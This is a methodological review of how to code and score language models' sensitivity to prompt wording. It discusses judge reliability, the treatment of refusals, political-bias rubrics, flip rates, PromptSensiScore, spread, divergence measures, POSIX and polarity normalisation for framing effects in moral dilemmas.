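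For the human check, three students who didn't know the purpose of the study each marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. Each question had 12 replies, all from one model, which made 3,600 replies and 10,800 judgments in total. Kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge was 0.92 overall. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students' agreement with one another was only slightly higher (0.69).

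A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy across templates was 0.020 when Gemini marked its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. Most of the variation under Gemini's own marking therefore seems to come from the judge.

Hua and colleagues make a strong case that rigid scoring can create large swings in accuracy and rankings. Their further conclusion, that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, is less convincing. When students judged the answers, at least one template changed the result on 27% of all questions and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Coding errors may explain some of this on NarrativeQA, but the students' agreement on GPQA Diamond was 0.91. Using twelve templates does give each question's result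 many chances to change. Even so, average accuracy can stay steady only because gains and losses cancel out, as they did in the studies of paraphrased questions.

Scoring correctness also hides changes from one wrong answer to another. If the question were how far the lorry is over its limit, a model might reply "half a tonne" to one wording and "three tonnes" to another. Both are wrong, so both get the same correctness score. It is better to code the answer itself and work out correctness afterwards.

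### Replies that contain no answer

Some replies refuse the question, avoid it or can't be deciphered, and the treatment of these replies can change a result considerably. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B. The second wording states that those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. (The second version never states outright that A is safe, and it doesn't cover an exact tie, so the two are not perfectly equivalent.)

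Each model answered each wording 20 times. A program looked for a plain "A" or "B", then for looser patterns, and passed anything still ambiguous to a judge model.

| Wording | A | B | Unusable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, stressing individual survival | 1,472 | 70 | 98 | 1,640 |
| Second, stressing collective survival | 346 | 1,128 | 166 | 1,640 |

If the unusable replies stay in the total, the share choosing B rises from 4.3% (70 of 1,640) to 68.8% (1,128 of 1,640), a gap of 64.5 percentage points. If they are dropped, it rises from 4.5% (70 of 1,542) to 76.5% (1,128 of 1,474), a gap of 72.0 points.

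Wang and Zhang report the 64.5-point gap, which measures how much more often someone using the second wording will get B. The larger figure describes only the replies that contained a choice. It is a fair estimate for all replies only if the models that avoided choosing would have split the same way as the rest, which the data don't show. The share of unusable replies also rose from 6.0% to 10.1%, so the wording may have affected whether models answered as well as what they chose.

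Researchers can calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps instead of guessing how to code the unusable replies. Counting all 98 unusable replies to the first wording as B and all 166 to the second as A gives the smallest gap, 58.5 points. Counting them the opposite way gives the largest, 74.6 points, so the framing effect is large in either case.

Whether unusable replies count matters more for single families of models, though. Claude models never chose B in the first wording and never chose A in the second, but 70 of their 280 replies to the first and 80 of 280 to the second were unusable. Their gap is 71 points if these replies count and 100 if they don't. Llama models had no unusable replies and a gap of 85 points, so Claude is less sensitive to wording than Llama when unusable replies count and more sensitive when they are excluded.

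Wang and Zhang put refusals and all other unusable replies into one category. A codebook should separate them, because they have different causes and need different treatment.

| Reply to the lorry question | Code | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't advise on vehicle safety" | Refusal | Keep it in the total, and report the refusal rate for each wording |
| "That depends on how you look at it" | No commitment | Keep it in the total, and don't assign it to the nearest answer |
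| "Probably not, but check the sign" | Over the limit | Count it as an answer, and record the hedge separately if it matters |
| A clear answer in a format the program can't read | Unparsed | Correct the program, then recode the replies to every wording |
| Text that stops before reaching a conclusion | Cut off | Raise the length limit, then rerun every wording |

Researchers can reasonably repeat a run that failed for technical reasons, but not one that ended in a refusal, because asking again until the model answers would hide any effect of the wording on refusals. Coding refusals as wrong answers can also mislead, because a rewording that causes more refusals would then seem to make the model less knowledgeable. Researchers should settle these rules before they see the results, or they may choose the treatment that gives the more striking number.

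Sometimes a model refuses an item in every wording. Two of the 20 dilemmas in Huang's study concerned veterinary cases. Several Claude configurations gave no usable answer to them in any of 128 attempts with options labelled A and B, while the GPT models answered every time. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison for all models and reported them separately. This keeps the comparison fair, but the main results apply only to the remaining dilemmas.

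### Coding decisions written in free text

Huang's main experiment systematically varied the yes/no format, but Huang also tested a way to avoid answer formats entirely. The model read a dilemma and two possible courses of action, then stated its decision in its own words, without a scale, a yes/no question or labelled options. A judge model recorded which course the reply had chosen, or that it made no clear commitment, without assessing whether the decision was right. Refusals had a separate code.

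Judges from two different families coded 23,035 replies from 21 model configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, with a kappa of 0.985. In 97.5% of cases, both found a clear commitment to the same course. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to anything. Reordering the options shown to the judge changed none of 2,257 verdicts, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123.

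Huang then coded 120 difficult cases by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. When Huang and a judge both found a commitment, they agreed on its direction, with one exception. Huang agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78% on whether there was a commitment, for kappas of 0.80 and 0.66. If a study's wordings make models hedge more, its results could therefore depend on which judge is used, even if both judges read every clear decision correctly.

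The free-text decisions also agreed with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses, with a median correlation of 0.87. This method is probably the best of the four for items like these. But each dilemma named two distinct courses, which makes transcription easy, and agreement this high is unlikely for open questions where a reply can take many positions.

### Rubrics for political replies

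OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) provide rubrics for judging replies to politically slanted prompts. These replies are harder to code than a single choice because the judge has to assess a whole piece of writing.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: 100 topics, each with five slants from charged liberal to charged conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair from opposing sides |
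| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Criteria | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side only, refusing without a valid reason | Equally helpful replies to both sides, acknowledging opposing views, refusing |
| Result | A score from 0 to 1, where lower is better | A separate percentage for each criterion |
| Published instructions | Simplified version | Full judge prompts |

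The rubrics measure different things. OpenAI's judge compares each reply with a standard of objectivity so strict that even the company's own model answers don't score zero. Anthropic's judge compares the two replies in a pair, so a model could do well on even-handedness by being equally unhelpful to both sides. That is one reason to read the score alongside the refusal rate. OpenAI includes unjustified refusals in its overall bias score, so readers need to see the score's five parts to tell whether a change came from slant or from refusals.

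Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* (version 1) explains how the judge's output becomes a percentage. The judge chooses between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and a statement that both are similarly helpful. If it gives the last option a probability above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed. For refusals and opposing views, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 5, and the program adds the probabilities of 4 and 5. A cut-off of 0.5 puts 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite categories, even though it treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same result. When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of opposing views with GPT-5's, it had to lower Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match them, so the percentage of replies that acknowledge the other side may depend heavily on the cut-off.

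As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.55. This result is almost the same as in the worked example above, with most pairs in one category. Anthropic recognises the imbalance and prefers a comparison with human raters, who agreed 85% of the time in a similar test. High agreement between models shows that they are consistent, but they could still be making the same mistakes.

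The judges differed most on Llama 4, which scored 66% for even-handedness in the main results, while the other five models scored 89% to 97%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's score therefore depends partly on how the judge codes evasion.

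Neither evaluation measures wording sensitivity as this report defines it. In OpenAI's set, a neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded", so the two differ in both the question and its assumptions. The prompts in Anthropic's pairs call for opposite arguments, so the replies should differ. Researchers could still study wording with either rubric by applying it to several paraphrases of one political prompt.

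### Judges react to wording too

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judge models by asking each question in a positive and a negative form, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A judge that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. In four tasks, the models assessed truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a reply gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. The last task had 300 examples and the others had 1,000 each.

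Every judge contradicted itself on some examples. The average contradiction rate over the four tasks ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. These averages can hide a serious weakness on a particular task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on only 4.3% of the grammar examples but on 70.9% of the toxicity examples. A judge that has passed a check on one task should therefore be checked again before it is used on another. Hwang and colleagues don't separate these contradictions from ordinary variation between repeats, which could account for part of the lower rates.

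*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) did include repeats. The study used five wordings of each judge prompt with five models and 33 combinations of dataset and task, for a total of 825 conditions. In one pair of wordings, the judges had to decide whether a reply was "understandable" or whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". When the judges saw the same prompt five times at a temperature near 0, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Between the five wordings, kappa was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the detailed results average 0.40. Ten people who rated examples using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

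Agreement was highest when the judge had something definite to check, with a kappa of 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence and 0.28 for the general quality of open-ended replies. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as rewording the prompt at a temperature near 0. A judge should therefore run at a low temperature where the model allows it.

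The wording of the judge prompt could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models by how correctly they answered SQuAD questions. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. In one of the dialogue tests, however, the ranking was the same under every wording.

Even random judge errors can make a stable model look sensitive to wording. Suppose a judge assigns each reply one of two codes and has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If a model always gives the same answer to both wordings of a question, its expected flip rate will still be 9.5% (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), because the codes differ whenever the judge miscodes exactly one of the two replies. Researchers can estimate the judge's error rate by having people code a sample of the replies, and they can check whether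 a result holds with a different judge or a reworded judge prompt.

Combining several wordings of the judge prompt may help, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. On UPHELD, a set of text comparisons, the judge's verdicts had a correlation with human scores of 0.42 when it used the original prompt, and 0.63 when the verdict was the one that more than half of five wordings agreed on. However, outside yes/no tasks, only 59% of cases had such a majority, so part of the gain comes from leaving out the cases on which the judge was least consistent. When Subasic and colleagues kept those cases and used the average score for them, the correlation was 0.61. On the two other datasets with human scores, averaging all five wordings for every case did better than this mixed method. The researchers didn't compare five wordings with five repeats of one prompt at a higher temperature, so some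 of the gain may come from asking the judge more than once.

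## Which formulas turn coded answers into a score?

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the loaded lorry is over its limit, and the right answer is "yes". The researcher words the question in four ways and runs each wording ten times.

| Phrasing | "Yes" answers out of 10 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | 9 | Yes |
| B | 8 | Yes |
| C | 6 | Yes |
| D | 4 | No |

Depending on the formula, this item's score can be anything from 0 to 1.

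### Flip rates

Most flip rates use one coded answer per phrasing, either the answer from a single run at temperature 0 or, as here, the most common answer over several runs. There are several ways to compare those answers, and some depend on which phrasing counts as the original.

| Score for this item | If A is the original | If D is the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip: 1 if at least one rewording changes the original answer | 1 | 1 |
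| Share of rewordings that change the original answer | 0.33 | 1 |
| Share of all pairs of phrasings that disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mismatch: 1 if the original answer differs from the most common one | 0 | 1 |

A dataset's rate is the average over its items. The pairwise score is 0.5 because D disagrees with the other three phrasings, so three of the six pairs disagree. The pairwise score doesn't depend on which phrasing is chosen as the original, so it suits phrasing sets with no standard wording.

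Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, compared a one-sided score with a pairwise one. They tested nine models that read both images and text on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. The one-sided score is the rate of flips, which are paraphrases that change the yes/no answer to the original question. On 500 of the questions, they also calculated the pairwise score, the share of all pairs of answers that disagreed. The two rates correlated at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order. They kept the one-sided rate because hospitals often have a standard wording in their protocols.

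That is good evidence that either rate can rank these models, but the numbers are not interchangeable. *PSF-Med* defines its rate per question but gives its main results per paraphrase. In those results, MedGemma-4B flipped on 6.7% of paraphrases for X-rays from a Boston hospital, and the larger MedGemma-27B on 10.6%. A second table, which covers only questions about whether a finding is present, gives 18.2% for the 4B model and 9.4% for the 27B, which reverses the order. The narrower set of questions may explain this, or the two tables may count different things.

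Measures that seem similar can also give different results. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and measured the flip rate and a standard deviation showing how much a model's success at finding the right answer varied with that answer's position. A different way of prompting a Llama model barely changed its flip rate, from 54.7% to 53.3%, but reduced the deviation from 5.6 to 0.8. The model still changed its answers about as often, but it favoured particular positions much less.

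A low flip rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that answers "yes" to everything never flips. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, MedGemma-27B kept its original answer on 85% of the questions about findings, while MedGemma-4B, which flipped more often on those questions, did so on 66%. Some of the larger model's stability may therefore come from ignoring the image.

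Flip rates also miss changes in confidence. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave a small Qwen model a kinetic energy problem and varied an irrelevant detail, the floor area of the laboratory. The model answered correctly every time, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest floor and the largest. They changed a fact rather than the wording, but a paraphrase could have the same kind of effect.

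Using one sampled answer per phrasing causes the opposite problem. In the lorry example, single runs of two different phrasings would disagree 46% of the time on average, but two runs of the same phrasing would disagree 41% of the time, so most of the apparent wording effect would be sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that studies with one sample per prompt may overestimate the prompt's effect for this reason. Taking the majority of ten runs helps, but C and D, with six and four "yes" answers, could easily have had the opposite majorities.

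### PromptSensiScore and strict accuracy

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, extended pairwise comparison to quality ratings. For an item with n phrasings, their score is

S = Σ |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| / [n(n − 1)/2],

where the sum runs over all pairs of phrasings. Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a judge model's rating between 0 and 1 if the task has no right answer. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all items. For the lorry question it is 0.5 with the most common answers, the same as the pairwise flip rate, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If Y is instead the share of correct answers in each phrasing, the score is 0.28. Like any score based on correctness, it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

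Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on four benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and they generally regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. A model that is nearly always right can easily score that low. With 12 prompts, a model with an average accuracy of 95% can't score above 0.10, no matter how its errors are distributed. This ceiling may partly explain why the more accurate models also had lower scores on the three easier benchmarks. The ceiling is an example of saturation, where answers are so close to 0% or 100% that a real effect of wording hardly shows. The highest possible score also depends on the number of prompts. It is 1 with two prompts, 0.67 with four and 0.55 with twelve.

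Later studies have checked PromptSensiScore against other measures. Liu and Chu found that, within a family of models, the score rises with their upper bound on differences in log probability, but each family had only two or three models. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that the score correlates strongly with the flip rate measured against an original wording, but tested this on only 50 medical examples. Neither result shows that the score predicts how much trouble users will have with a model.

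Strict accuracy gives credit for an item only if the model answers every phrasing correctly. Faghih and colleagues also report the opposite measure, which gives credit if the model answers at least one phrasing correctly. Going by the most common answer to each phrasing, the lorry question scores 0 on strict accuracy, 1 on the opposite measure and 0.75 on average accuracy. Among the models they tested, those with middling accuracy had the widest gap between the two measures.

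Faghih and colleagues interpret a single correct answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a model must write its own answer to a question about facts or mathematics. This is reasonable for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", but not for yes/no questions, where a model that guessed at random would answer at least one of four phrasings correctly 94% of the time.

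### Spread and standard deviation

Spread is the best result over a phrasing set minus the worst, or 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the lorry question. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* to measure how much formatting, such as capitals, colons and line breaks, changes a model's accuracy over a whole task. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and on several tasks it was over 70.

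Testing 320 formats on 1,000 examples each would take 320,000 runs, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that tests formats in small batches and gives more runs to those that look best or worst so far. With 51,200 runs, its estimate came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points for a method that divided the runs evenly.

Spread is easy to understand and useful to anyone who needs to know the worst case, but it depends only on the phrasings with the highest and lowest shares. An item with shares of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 has the same spread as one with 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

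The standard deviation uses all the phrasings:

s = √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (n − 1)],

where pᵢ is the share of "yes" answers for phrasing i and p̄ is the average share, here 0.675. The result is 0.22. Some studies divide by n instead of n − 1, which gives 0.19, so a paper needs to state which it used.

Neither number shows which way the answers shifted. To measure a framing effect, researchers should subtract the share for the first framing from the share for the second and keep the sign. If A and D were two framings, the shift from A to D would be −0.5.

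### What happens when researchers add phrasings

Some scores rise or fall just because a study tries more phrasings. The first three rows below assume that a model has a 95% chance of answering each phrasing of a yes/no question correctly and that its errors are independent. The last row assumes that the true rate of "yes" answers is 50% for every phrasing and that each phrasing has 30 repeats, so any spread is due to chance.

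| Score | 2 phrasings | 4 phrasings | 10 phrasings | 20 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that disagree | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Items with any flip from the original | 9.5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| Strict accuracy | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| Expected spread from chance alone | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

A model that fails on one phrasing of a hard question will probably fail on others too, so its errors are not independent. Adding phrasings therefore still raises the any-flip rate and lowers strict accuracy, but more slowly than it would if errors were independent. The number of phrasings can differ even within one benchmark. In *PSF-Med*, the Boston questions have 2.7 paraphrases each on average and the Spanish ones have 4.0, so an any-flip rate would probably be higher for the Spanish questions even if the models were equally stable on both.

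When answers are coded as right or wrong, PromptSensiScore behaves like the first row. The mismatch rate doesn't automatically grow with the number of phrasings either. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's mismatch rate fell by only about one percentage point when a stricter filter cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 4.4. They also report a pairwise score that allows a phrasing to be paired with itself. For the lorry question, this gives 0.375 instead of 0.5, and the difference shrinks as the number of phrasings grows.

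Spread is biased because it uses the extremes of several noisy results. With 30 repeats and a true rate of 50%, the standard error of each share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091. The highest of four such shares will on average be about 2.06 standard errors above the lowest, a spread of 0.19. With ten repeats and the lorry question's overall rate of 67.5%, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 0.30. The observed spread of 0.5 therefore doesn't establish a 50-point effect of wording.

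Spread can also be too low. A handful of phrasings is unlikely to include the best and worst that a user might write, and Sclar and colleagues describe their results from ten formats as a lower bound. They estimate that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Spread therefore tends to understate the gap between all possible phrasings, even though it tends to overstate the gap between the phrasings in a study. Spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of phrasings and repeats.

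Sampling noise raises the standard deviation too, but adding phrasings doesn't make the problem steadily worse. In the setting of the table's last row, it would level off at about 0.09. If each phrasing has K repeats, with K at least 2, researchers can subtract the expected noise:

corrected variance = s² − average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1).

For the lorry question, the corrected variance is 0.049 − 0.020 = 0.029, so the corrected standard deviation is 0.17 instead of 0.22. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) also distinguishes how much an agent's chance of success varies across equivalent versions of a programming task from how much its results vary on one version.

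### Entropy and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two scores for tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. The first, which they call sensitivity, averages the model's answers over all phrasings and measures how evenly they are divided:

S = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c) / ln C,

where p̄(c) is the average probability of category c and C is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are evenly divided among all the categories. It doesn't require knowing the right answer.

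Errica and colleagues ran 30 phrasings at temperature 0, which gives one answer per phrasing. The lorry question would then have three "yes" answers and one "no", for a score of 0.81. Using all 40 answers gives 0.91. But a model that answered "yes" 67.5% of the time in every phrasing would also score 0.91, even though the wording had no effect on its answers. For the lorry question, the entropy within each phrasing averages 0.78, so only 0.13 of the 0.91 comes from differences between phrasings. Anyone who uses this score with repeats or token probabilities should report the part that comes from those differences rather than the total.

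Studies also scale entropy scores differently. Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases rather than the logarithm of the number of categories. For a yes/no question in four phrasings, dividing by ln 4 instead of ln 2 would halve the score.

The second score, consistency, compares different items that have the same right answer. It is 1 minus the total variation distance,

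TVD = ½ Σ |p̄₁(c) − p̄₂(c)|,

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average answers to the two items. The lorry example has only one item, so suppose a second question whose right answer is also "yes" gets that answer 90% of the time. The distance is 0.225 and the consistency is 0.775. Errica and colleagues average this over all pairs of items in a category. Their formula includes each item paired with itself, which always gives 1 and so raises the average in a small category.

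A model can do well on one score and poorly on the other. On the seven-category Web of Science dataset, with the simplest prompts, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.04 and a consistency of 0.48. Its answers rarely depended on the phrasing, but it often put texts from the same category into different categories. Consistency therefore reflects ordinary classification errors as well as the effects of wording, and Errica and colleagues recommend it mainly when sensitivity is at least about 0.1.

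### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

If researchers can see token probabilities, they can compare two phrasings without waiting for an answer to change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between probability distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)],

where t runs over the possible tokens or coded answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Treating the observed shares as probabilities, the divergence is 0.55 from A to D but 0.75 from D to A. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p does not, which often happens when researchers estimate probabilities from ten repeats.

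The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). For phrasings A and D it is 0.15, and the average over all six pairs is 0.06. Estimates from a few repeats are again too high. Even if two phrasings had identical answer probabilities, ten answers to each would give an average divergence of about 0.025.

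*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to study how a model's next token changes when a prompt mentions the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases it examines, 20 tokens account for over 90% of the total, and most of these tokens begin meaningful words. The score is therefore not just a sum of tiny changes across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

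The result depends on where in the reply researchers measure the probabilities. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two options. The first is to feed the model the correct answer and compare probabilities throughout that answer. This can make a model look consistent when its own replies differ, because an early difference can't grow as the reply continues. The second is to compare probabilities only for the first token of the reply, which shows whether the model starts the same way but not whether it reaches the same conclusion.

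A study may need different data for divergences and flip rates. For example, *Compared to What?* (2026) calculates divergences from the next-token probabilities of a single run, but flip rates from the majority answer across three runs.

### POSIX

POSIX applies a similar idea to whole replies. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, start from the principle that if two prompts mean the same, the reply to one should be about equally probable after the other. For N phrasings x₁ to x_N and their replies y₁ to y_N, the score is

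ψ = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |ln[P(yⱼ|xᵢ)/P(yⱼ|xⱼ)]|,

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply j. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items. It is 0 for a model whose probabilities don't depend on the phrasing, and has no upper limit. It requires no coding scheme or right answer, but researchers must be able to look up the probability of a reply that the model didn't write for that prompt.

We can approximate ψ for the lorry data by assuming that each reply is one token and that the observed shares are the true probabilities. The replies are then "yes" to A, B and C and "no" to D, and ψ is 0.57. Nearly half of this comes from the "no", which has a probability of 0.6 after D but only 0.1 after A. The logarithm gives such unlikely replies a lot of weight.

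Dividing by length makes long and short replies comparable on average, but it can lower the score for a change that matters. If a reply were 50 tokens long and only the probability of its first word changed, the same reversal from "yes" to "no" would count one-fiftieth as much as in a one-token reply. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that the score can be high for replies that mean the same thing but use different words.

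The POSIX paper calculated its index for eight open models using 60 variants of each prompt, divided equally among typos, new templates and paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions, new templates had the largest effect on every model. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the largest effect on six of the eight. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always lowered the POSIX score.

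### The interaction-based metric

All the scores so far depend on a model's answers or the probabilities of its replies. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead at how combinations of words in a question contribute to the answer. They hide each possible combination of words in turn and record the log-odds of the right answer, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer.

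For two words, the interaction is the log-odds with both visible, minus the log-odds with only the first visible, minus the log-odds with only the second, plus the log-odds with neither. It measures what the words contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. Qin and colleagues' example is "green hand", which can mean a beginner although neither word does.

They then change the template around the question and compare each interaction I with its new value I′:

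|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2].

This value is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The metric is the average of this value over all interactions above a minimum size, then over questions and pairs of templates.

Across 50 open models, the scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are high values on a scale with a maximum of 2, since an interaction that keeps its sign has to grow or shrink more than fourfold to reach 1.27. The templates differed only in details such as capitals and separators. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

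Qin and colleagues conclude that comparing answers misses hidden instability. Their metric is negatively correlated with the share of questions on which a model's answer stays the same, and the ranking of models hardly depends on the minimum size they chose. But large changes in individual interactions can cancel out, and users see only the total. The formula also counts a small interaction that changes sign as heavily as a large one. The metric is more useful for investigating why models are sensitive than for predicting how often they will change their answers.

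Qin and colleagues' sensitivity score also leads to a different conclusion from POSIX about instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a basic model into one that follows requests. Nearly all the tuned models they tested had lower sensitivity than the basic versions, and they report the same pattern for paraphrases of open-ended instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues found lower POSIX scores in three of four tuned models when they changed the templates of multiple-choice questions, but higher scores in all four when they paraphrased open-ended instructions. The studies covered several of the same model families, so the formulas may be part of the reason for the disagreement. A claim that some kind of training reduces prompt sensitivity should therefore name both the score and the type of rewording.

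The method requires a lot of computation because a question with ten words has 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden words, and one with twenty has over a million. Qin and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by hiding only informative words or treating phrases as single units.

### Matching the formula to the purpose

In the table, "text" means that the researcher needs only the model's written replies, which any chat service provides.

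| Purpose | Formula | Access and data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often a rewording changes the answer to a standard question | Share of rewordings that flip the original answer | Text |
| How often two equivalent phrasings disagree | Pairwise flip rate | Text |
| Whether any tested phrasing changes the answer | Any-flip rate, with the same number of phrasings for every item | Text |
| How much correctness or quality differs between phrasings | PromptSensiScore | Text, and right answers or a judge's ratings |
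| How many items a model gets right in every phrasing | Strict accuracy, with the same number of phrasings for every item | Text and right answers |
| The gap between the best and worst phrasing | Spread, reported with the spread expected by chance | Text, right answers if scoring accuracy, and repeats if the model samples its output |
| Typical variation between phrasings | Standard deviation, corrected for noise | Text, with at least two repeats per phrasing |
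| The size and direction of a framing effect | Signed difference in the share choosing one answer | Text, with repeats or many items |
| How divided a model's choice of category is | Entropy-based sensitivity | Text at temperature 0; otherwise subtract the entropy within phrasings |
| Whether a model treats items with the same right answer alike | Consistency | Text and right answers |
| Shifts in probability too small to change the answer | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Token probabilities, or many repeats |
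| Changes in free-text replies without coding them | POSIX | Probabilities of chosen replies after each prompt |
| Which combinations of words behave differently | Interaction-based metric | Token probabilities for many partly hidden versions of each question |

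## How can a pull from the wording be separated from a pull from the answer format?

A model that answers "no" both to "Is the loaded lorry within the limit?" and to "Is the loaded lorry over the limit?" contradicts itself. A flip rate would count the contradiction but not show its cause. The model may have misread a question, or it may prefer the word "no", prefer whichever option the prompt lists last, or tend to reject any claim it is asked about. Those preferences concern the answer format, and better wording of the question may not remove them.

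Moral questions are especially exposed to this problem because they have no correct answer to check against. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models often gave the same answer to a moral question and to its reverse, which is called yes–no bias. According to PsyPost, the people they tested did not do this. They suggest, according to 404 Media, that the bias comes from the later training in which companies try to turn a model into a well-behaved chatbot. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements can't be upheld.

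### Polarity normalisation and the Syntactic Variation Index

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) make answers to positive and negative questions comparable by recording whether each answer endorses the same action. Agreeing that someone should rob a store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that they should not. Elkins and Chun call this step logical polarity normalisation.

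They used 14 ethical scenarios and framed the proposal in each one four ways. In one scenario, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a business that would be easy to break into. The percentages in the table are average endorsement rates over all 14 scenarios.

| Framing | Proposal about the family | Counts as endorsing | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
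|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "should rob the store to pay for the surgery" | Agree | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Negated | "should not rob the store to pay for the surgery" | Disagree | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Goal | "should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Negated goal | "should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | Disagree | 49% | 61% | 97% |

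Each model answered each version 30 times. For one model and one scenario, the Syntactic Variation Index is the spread in endorsement rates:

SVI = max P(f) − min P(f),

where P(f) is the endorsement rate under framing f. A model that always endorsed the robbery, or always rejected it, would score 0.

The mean over 23 models was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.63. Small open models averaged 0.81, while US and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 and OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, scored 1.00. (Elkins and Chun give a total of 39,975 valid decisions, but 23 models could have produced at most 38,640, so the total appears to include answers from three models they excluded.)

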